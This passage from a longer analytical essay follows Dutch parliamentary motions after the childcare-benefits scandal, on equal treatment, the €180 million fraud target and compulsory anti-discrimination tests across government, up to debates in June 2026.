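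That third ground is weakest on dual nationality. Van Nispen had said that the risk model used a second nationality as an indicator. Mulder replied that, according to answers from an earlier investigation, the model had consistently treated people with a Dutch and a foreign passport as Dutch. Maatoug then explained that second nationalities had been kept in a different system, TVS, where they should not have been. The committee had also found lists and scorecards that gave points for a second nationality, but could not establish whether anyone had used them.

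Mulder seems to have been right about the model. His correction doesn't clear the benefits branch, though, because the model did use nationality itself, and the data protection authority had found no objective justification for that. One such violation is enough to support the motion's conclusion. Because of the BSN indicator, Dutch citizens with a migration background could also get a higher score even if the model didn't use their second nationality.

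The second part of the motion was milder than Van Baarle's speech. It did not include the ban, the training or the penalties he had found missing from the report. The government could comply by naming almost any additional measure.

The House voted in the early hours of 26 April. These are the results for both motions in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024):

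| Groups | Stultiens: endorse the whole report | Van Baarle: endorse the finding on equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| SP, GroenLinks-PvdA, PvdD, DENK, Volt, D66, NSC, VVD, ChristenUnie, SGP, CDA, JA21 | For | For |
| BBB, FVD | For | Against |
| PVV | Against | Against |

Both motions passed, and no group explained its vote. BBB's position is hard to follow, because its MP Keijzer had said that afternoon that her group shared the committee's conclusions, which included the violation of equal treatment. Perhaps BBB objected to the additional measures. Keijzer had earlier asked whether the government would still be allowed to check people if the equal treatment act applied to it, and Van Nispen had told her that it would, as long as it did not discriminate.

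JA21's support is more striking, because its leader Eerdmans had seen nothing wrong in 2022 with a tax office that built risk profiles from nationality. Now his group endorsed the finding that the state had violated the right to equal treatment. It is doubtful whether he would have voted for a text that called this institutional racism. Van Baarle left the term out of the motion and won a majority ranging from the Socialists to JA21.

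### A response from the next cabinet

The government took more than seven months to respond in substance. The outgoing cabinet sent a first reaction on 14 June 2024. It expressed appreciation for the committee's work and took note of the "painful conclusions", but thought it proper to leave the substantive response to its successor. The next cabinet took office in July, with ministers from the PVV and BBB, two of the three parties that had voted against Van Baarle's motion. Its minister of social affairs and state secretary for finance sent the full response on 5 December (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2024).

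MPs debated the report with the government on 15 January 2025. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2025), the minister of social affairs spoke about the culture of public services and enforcement in social security, the state secretary for finance about the benefits system, and the interior minister about good governance and fundamental rights.

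That is a normal way to run a debate, but it suits Van Baarle's subject badly because the right to equal treatment came under the interior minister, while the indicators that had violated it came from a service under the finance ministry. Inge van Dijk of the CDA had raised this concern in April 2024. She said that after earlier inquiries each ministry had done its own small part, and the House had struggled to see whether the whole problem was being solved. Van Nispen had no ready answer and said a majority of MPs would have to force the government to write a single progress report if they wanted one.

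### The €180 million target

In the January debate, Van Baarle and other MPs tabled the *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s.* (2025), which addressed a different cause of the scandal, a savings target in the first Rutte cabinet's 2010 coalition agreement. The cabinet had planned to gain €180 million from fighting social security fraud. According to the motion, this led to wrong incentives in the government and had destructive consequences for parents who received childcare benefit. The motion asks the government to start from the principle that there will be no savings targets for fighting social security fraud.

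Keijzer and Maatoug had explained in April 2024 how the €180 million was calculated. The CPB, the government's economic forecasting agency, multiplied the number of cases of fraud and rule-breaking by about €3,200, the average benefit over three months. That implies some 56,000 cases. But the municipalities' figures also included people who had failed to pass on information correctly, many of them by mistake, and the calculation treated those mistakes as fraud.

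The error became hard to correct once the amount was in the financial table of a coalition agreement. Maatoug said that the ministry did ask what the figure was based on, but people felt they could not depart from it. When officials found that they couldn't reach the fraud target, the government increased the planned saving on childcare benefit instead, although tax officials warned that they could not collect that much there. The tax office finally filled part of the gap by taking resources away from the department that handled objections and appeals, which made it harder for people to show that they hadn't committed fraud.

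The cabinet's target was also oddly high, since it hoped to gain more from social security fraud than the later estimate of all such fraud. The Socialist leader Dijk read out estimates from the report, which put social security fraud in 2013 at €153 million and tax fraud at €4.2 billion. These estimates may not cover quite the same things as the CPB's figures.

The fines show the same pressure. Van Baarle had asked the committee why the maximum fine in the 2012 law commonly known as the fraud act had become the standard in practice. Maatoug traced the difference through the documents. Ministers had written to the House in March 2011 that the fine would be 100% of the amount involved. The act said "at most" that amount, but the decree implementing it again set the fine at the full amount. MPs had only a summary of the decree when they debated the act. Agencies had warned the ministry that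 they had little room to consider how far someone was to blame, and in November 2014 the highest social security court ruled that they must have more room.

In his earlier motion, on institutional racism, Van Baarle asked the House to condemn how the state had chosen its suspects. In this one he attacked the target that made the state need so many of them. He had connected the two issues in April 2024, when he spoke of racism and of an "inhuman business case" in the same opening minutes. Opponents can accept an argument about targets more easily because it doesn't require anyone to admit to prejudice. The committee could also document the target far better than the origin of the indicators.

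But a target cannot explain why officials gave points for nationality. It pressures officials to find money, but they could have looked for it among Dutch-born claimants or wealthy taxpayers. Their assumptions about who commits fraud determined where they looked. The two causes reinforce each other, since an official who must produce results quickly has little reason to question a profile that seems to produce them. Without the target, the profile would still have been discriminatory, though it might have harmed fewer people.

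The motion stays close to a recommendation that the House had already endorsed through Stultiens. The committee wanted the effort against fraud to match the estimated amount of fraud, with no business cases or other perverse incentives. But Maatoug thought governments should estimate what a measure will bring in and change the figure when they learn it is wrong, which the budget cycle allows several times a year. Sneller of D66 doubted that this would work, because parties negotiate hard over each amount and all of them must agree to reopen it. His doubt is the best argument for Van Baarle's solution, because it is safer not to set a target if coalition partners won't correct a bad one.

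However, the motion's wording covers only social security, which the committee treated as separate from the income-related benefits that the benefits branch pays. The €180 million target began in social security and spread to childcare benefit when officials could not meet it. Van Baarle's rule would have prevented that target, but a cabinet could still set one directly for fraud with childcare or rent benefit.

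## The demand for compulsory measures in every government body

Van Baarle's broadest demand began with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which pays neither benefits nor student grants. In December 2022, a study commissioned by the ministry found institutional racism there. Van Baarle later recalled that some people at the ministry had called people of colour "Zwarte Piet", after the blackface character in the Dutch Sinterklaas celebrations, and had talked terribly about countries of origin. On 13 December he asked interior minister Bruins Slot for a letter on how the government would do more to combat institutional racism. The House also wanted the study extended to other ministries.

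### A survey instead of the same study

In her answer of 25 January 2023, Bruins Slot called discrimination a serious problem within central government and cited the latest staff survey (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023). About 9% of staff had experienced some form of discrimination in 2021, including 1% because of their skin colour. On a separate question, 15% said they had noticed discrimination around them, including 3% based on skin colour and 2% based on religion. Civil servants with a migration background encountered discrimination far more often than their colleagues.

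She planned a new edition of the survey with more detailed questions about racism and how managers responded to it. Independent researchers would also hold focus groups. She relied on the State Commission (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) to cover how government treats citizens. The cabinet had appointed the commission in 2022 to examine government for discrimination and ethnic profiling.

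The next day, Van Baarle asked her in committee to repeat the Foreign Affairs study at every other ministry. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), she replied that the survey and focus groups would cover all ministries together and that she would have the results that year. This was less than he had asked for. The Foreign Affairs study led to a conclusion about one ministry, which then had to respond. Combined results make it easier for each ministry to assume the problem is mostly elsewhere.

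The survey results reached the House in February 2024, and the focus-group report was still at the interior ministry that September. One in ten civil servants had experienced racism at work in the past year, rising to almost one in three among those with a non-European background.

The 1% and 10% figures measure different things, so they do not show that racism rose within a few years. The older figure counted discrimination because of skin colour, while the new survey was the first to ask specifically about racism, which people can also experience because of their name or descent. Uitermark, by then interior minister, called the survey a baseline measurement and wanted to repeat it every two years.

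### Racism among colleagues and discrimination against citizens

A staff survey can measure how many civil servants experience racism at work, but not whether a fraud check selects people by descent. DUO's distance criterion would have had the same effect even if everyone in the office had treated each other well, and a ministry that runs no fraud checks can still have a hostile workplace.

In his motion of 23 May 2023, Van Baarle states that institutional racism is the basis of the "benefits crime", his term for the childcare-benefit affair. He adds that the response differs between ministries and is mostly non-committal. He asks for measures against discrimination "within central government" that are compulsory where possible. The motion's first sentence concerns harm done to parents, but the request is broad enough that the government could meet it with staff training alone.

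There is a case for linking discrimination among an organisation's staff to how it treats the public. Rajkowski of the VVD told the House in September 2024 that, according to several studies, organisations with discrimination among staff also tend to discriminate against the public. A colleague who felt free to object might have stopped the analysts who wrote the tax office's manuals. A better workplace also makes managers more likely to listen to warnings, which they didn't do at DUO.

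But it doesn't replace an examination of the checks themselves. Bruins Slot seems to have understood this for her own ministry. In 2022 she asked its agencies that deal directly with citizens to analyse their risk of institutional racism, and she wanted all of its agencies to include the subject in their yearly planning and reporting. Van Baarle wanted something close to this in every government body, but Bruins Slot limited it to the ministry she ran.

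### The protocol motion

In the debate of 26 January 2023, Van Baarle also returned to his deferred motion for a protocol that government bodies would follow once they discover that a policy or algorithm discriminates. He asked what he could change to get a more favourable judgement from the minister.

Bruins Slot first thought that Van Baarle might mean rules for misconduct at work. He explained that he meant how the government responds to its own discrimination, including whether it informs the people it has harmed, orders an outside investigation, and penalizes or trains the officials involved. He said this differed from case to case. In the benefits scandal, the government had informed people who were on blacklists. The immigration service (IND) had not told company directors that they were on a list, and nobody had informed the older people with a migration background whom officials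 had profiled using the population register.

The minister agreed that more uniformity would be good, but found it very hard to imagine a single protocol for such different situations. Her state secretary was working on a framework for checking algorithms for bias throughout their use, but a discriminatory law or policy would need a different kind of correction.

Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 then asked what a single mother on welfare could do if an algorithm selected her for a check and this later turned out to be racism. Bruins Slot said that the principle would always be to inform people when something goes wrong. Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that this was not in any protocol and hadn't happened in the IND case. The minister promised to take the question to the state secretary and come back with an answer.

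Bruins Slot had a good argument against prescribing the same remedy for every case, but it is much weaker against the short list of minimum steps Van Baarle described. Notifying people, finding out who was responsible and considering an outside investigation make sense whether the cause is a formula or a manual. The DUO affair broke five months later, and the government improvised its response over almost three years. A protocol could have settled much earlier whom DUO had to inform and who would look for the victims, though it wouldn't have settled the amounts.

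### From "where possible" to the whole public sector

The motion of May 2023 was the first of three in which the demand for compulsion became steadily wider:

| Date | Bodies covered | What would become compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Central government | Measures against discrimination "where possible", with a yearly report |
| 12 September 2024 | Every central government organisation | Institutional measures, with the same goals, the same way of accounting for them and one norm for managers |
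| 10 June 2026 | The whole public sector | Periodic use of two discrimination tests |

The first gave a minister wide discretion, because "where possible" lets the government decide what is possible. Bruins Slot had already written in January 2023 that she would explore a less voluntary approach, such as compulsory training or compulsory discussion of racism in yearly appraisals.

By September 2024 Van Baarle had lost patience. In the Tweede Kamer's debate on the survey, *Het bericht dat een op de tien rijksambtenaren racisme op de werkvloer*, he said that his adopted motion of April 2023 had asked for compulsory training and that the government had produced only studies. The complaints committee for all of central government was a better example of delay. Ministers had first promised it for January 2024, then for some time in 2024, and Uitermark now expected it in spring 2025. She also couldn't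 say how many civil servants had been penalized for discrimination, because nobody had recorded it.

Uitermark had evidence against part of Van Baarle's demand. Experts had told the government that compulsory measures help at the level of the organisation but do not help to change people's opinions and behaviour, partly because compulsory training can provoke resistance. Van Baarle called this the world upside down, saying it spared the bullies and abandoned the victims. His objection is understandable, but victims gain nothing from a compulsory course if it makes people resentful and leaves their behaviour unchanged.

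Van Baarle's motion was more careful than his speech. In it, he cited what the experts had said in favour of compulsion and asked only for compulsory institutional measures. The minister could therefore no longer object that the measures wouldn't work and had to argue that she had no power to impose them.

### Each minister for their own ministry

Bruins Slot had argued in her letter that each minister is responsible for how their own ministry and its civil servants function, while the interior minister looks after central government as a whole. Uitermark concluded from this that she could encourage, coordinate and monitor, but could not tell the education minister what to do without a statutory power to do so. She therefore advised the House to reject the motion.

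Van Baarle answered that ministries already have to follow common rules on information management, IT security, and workplace health and safety. He said that if a new law was necessary, the minister could find out what it should contain. Uitermark said this was very different, but she did not explain why common rules are possible for IT and not for discrimination.

Her argument shows only that the interior minister can't do this alone, but Van Baarle's motion was addressed to the whole government. The cabinet jointly adopted the national programme against discrimination in 2022, so ministers can bind themselves together. Chakor of GroenLinks-PvdA submitted a motion that evening to give the interior minister power over the other ministries, including the power to set targets and impose penalties. Uitermark advised against that too.

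Van Baarle and the minister then negotiated over the wording, in an exchange the chair compared to a market. Van Baarle offered to replace "compulsory" with "binding agreements" and to give the minister six months. She accepted the six months and the agreements, but not the word "binding". She also refused his next suggestion, "enforce through agreements". Van Baarle kept his original text, and the House was left with her promise of agreements within six months. He had reason to be wary, because he had been complaining about unenforceable agreements for a year and a half.

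Another of his motions that evening would have dismissed every civil servant who had demonstrably discriminated or carried out discriminatory policy. It connects the workplace and the fraud checks more directly than his other proposals, but it is also the least convincing of them, because it would treat a manager who ignored warnings the same as a clerk who followed an approved instruction. Uitermark advised against it because the nature and seriousness of each case matter.

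Bamenga of D66 made a milder proposal, to include responsibility for a workplace free of racism in every manager's job description and appraisal. Uitermark could accept this if she only had to "promote" it, and Bamenga agreed. The House adopted his motion, but at a debate on 29 January 2025 he was still asking her to act on it before the summer, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025).

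The same division of responsibility came up in a lawsuit that Bamenga recalls in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024). He and several human rights organisations had sued over ethnic profiling by the Marechaussee, the military police who guard the borders. The appeal court ruled that the Marechaussee could no longer use ethnicity in its risk profiles. A state secretary first said that this obviously applied to others too, but two months later the cabinet wrote that the ruling did not directly affect other government services. Perhaps the best reason for a rule that covers every service is that the same mistake can otherwise continue for years while each one waits for its own ruling or scandal.

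### The State Commission's two tests

In that debate, on 16 April 2024, Van Baarle asked interior minister Hugo de Jonge how the State Commission's examination of government could become permanent. He doubted whether the commission, which was working on a pilot, had the means to examine the whole government. A temporary commission can't keep checking thousands of work processes, so a permanent examination requires a tool that organisations can use themselves.

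The commission eventually recommended two tests for the entire public sector. The Discriminatietoets Publieke Dienstverlening covers public services, where an organisation deals with citizens. The Discriminatietoets Beleidsprocessen covers how officials make policy. Having both makes sense because discrimination can enter at either stage. A policy may contain a skewed criterion from the start, as at DUO, or staff may add their own assumptions when they carry it out, as at the tax office.

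Bruins Slot told MPs in January 2023 that the government's guide for making policy and legislation already included a discrimination test, which officials use to judge whether a distinction is justified. Such a test helps when officials can see the distinction on paper. In April 2024, Palmen of NSC asked whether a selection based on objective criteria can still result in indirect discrimination. DUO's distance criterion shows that it can. To detect such discrimination, an organisation has to check who is actually selected, and keep checking after the policy has started.

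In January 2025 the commission advised public service providers to assume that discrimination can occur in their own organisation, and that incidents may point to a structural pattern. It also wanted central government to take charge. Tseggai of GroenLinks-PvdA warned that so many ministers are currently involved that none of them feels responsible.

The House later adopted a motion by Van Nispen and others that asked the government to make sure public service providers used the test. The government nevertheless decided to keep the test voluntary and to appoint a project team to encourage its use.

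The interior minister could not make the tests compulsory by letter alone. The cabinet could require ministries to use them by a joint decision, but requiring the same of municipalities, which have their own elected councils, would almost certainly take a law. In 2023, Bruins Slot cited municipalities' autonomy to resist a legal duty for them to have an anti-discrimination policy, although two-thirds had none and the share with one had grown by only 2% in five years. Van Baarle pointed out that municipalities are required to have a housing policy.

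Such a law would also have to say how often an organisation must take the test, who sees the results and what happens if they are bad. Otherwise an organisation can fill in the form and carry on as before. In April 2024, Deen of the PVV complained about a "mountain of paper" of evaluations, programmes and guidelines against discrimination. He used it to question the whole policy, but the complaint also applies to a compulsory test without consequences.

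### June 2026

The State Commission presented its final report on 9 June 2026. The Tweede Kamer's *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* records a short debate with interior minister Pieter Heerma the next day, in which MPs tabled motions. Van Baarle read out six in about two minutes, which left no time to argue for them. In one, he asked the government to make periodic use of both tests compulsory throughout the public sector, citing only the commission's advice. In another, he asked for municipalities to be legally required to have a local anti-discrimination policy.

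He also signed a milder motion by Bamenga, together with Verkuijlen of the VVD, Tseggai, and Ceder of the ChristenUnie. It accepts that the test is voluntary and asks the government to aim for as many organisations as possible to use it, up to all of them, except those with a comparable instrument. The VVD's signature suggests that a voluntary test could get further in the House than a compulsory one. Bamenga said he wanted to push the minister precisely because the test would not be compulsory for now.

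Beckerman of the Socialist Party wanted to deal with the profiles first. She said, without naming a source, that more than 50 of the tax office's algorithms had turned out to be discriminatory and unlawful. But an algorithm that treats every group alike can still be unlawful, for example because the tax office had no proper basis for using someone's data. We therefore can't tell from her figure how many of the algorithms put people at a disadvantage because of their descent. If a fair share of them did, the admission of 2022 had not been enough to end discrimination in the one organisation that had made it.

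Her motion asked the government to carry out the recommendations in another State Commission report, *Principes voor profilering*. As she summarised them, the government should stop its current data-driven profiling and limit new uses until it can guarantee that the systems are fair and respect human rights. This goes further than Van Baarle's motion on the tests, which would let an agency keep using a profile while testing it. The two motions could work together, since a test is one way to show that an agency may start using a profile again.

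Opposition had also become more explicit. Clemminck of JA21 proposed abolishing the national coordinator against discrimination and racism because the Netherlands already has laws, reporting centres and supervisors. Schenk of Forum voor Democratie said the State Commission's final report amounted to more racism against white Dutch people. Bamenga hoped the House would soon hold a full debate on the commission's recommendations.
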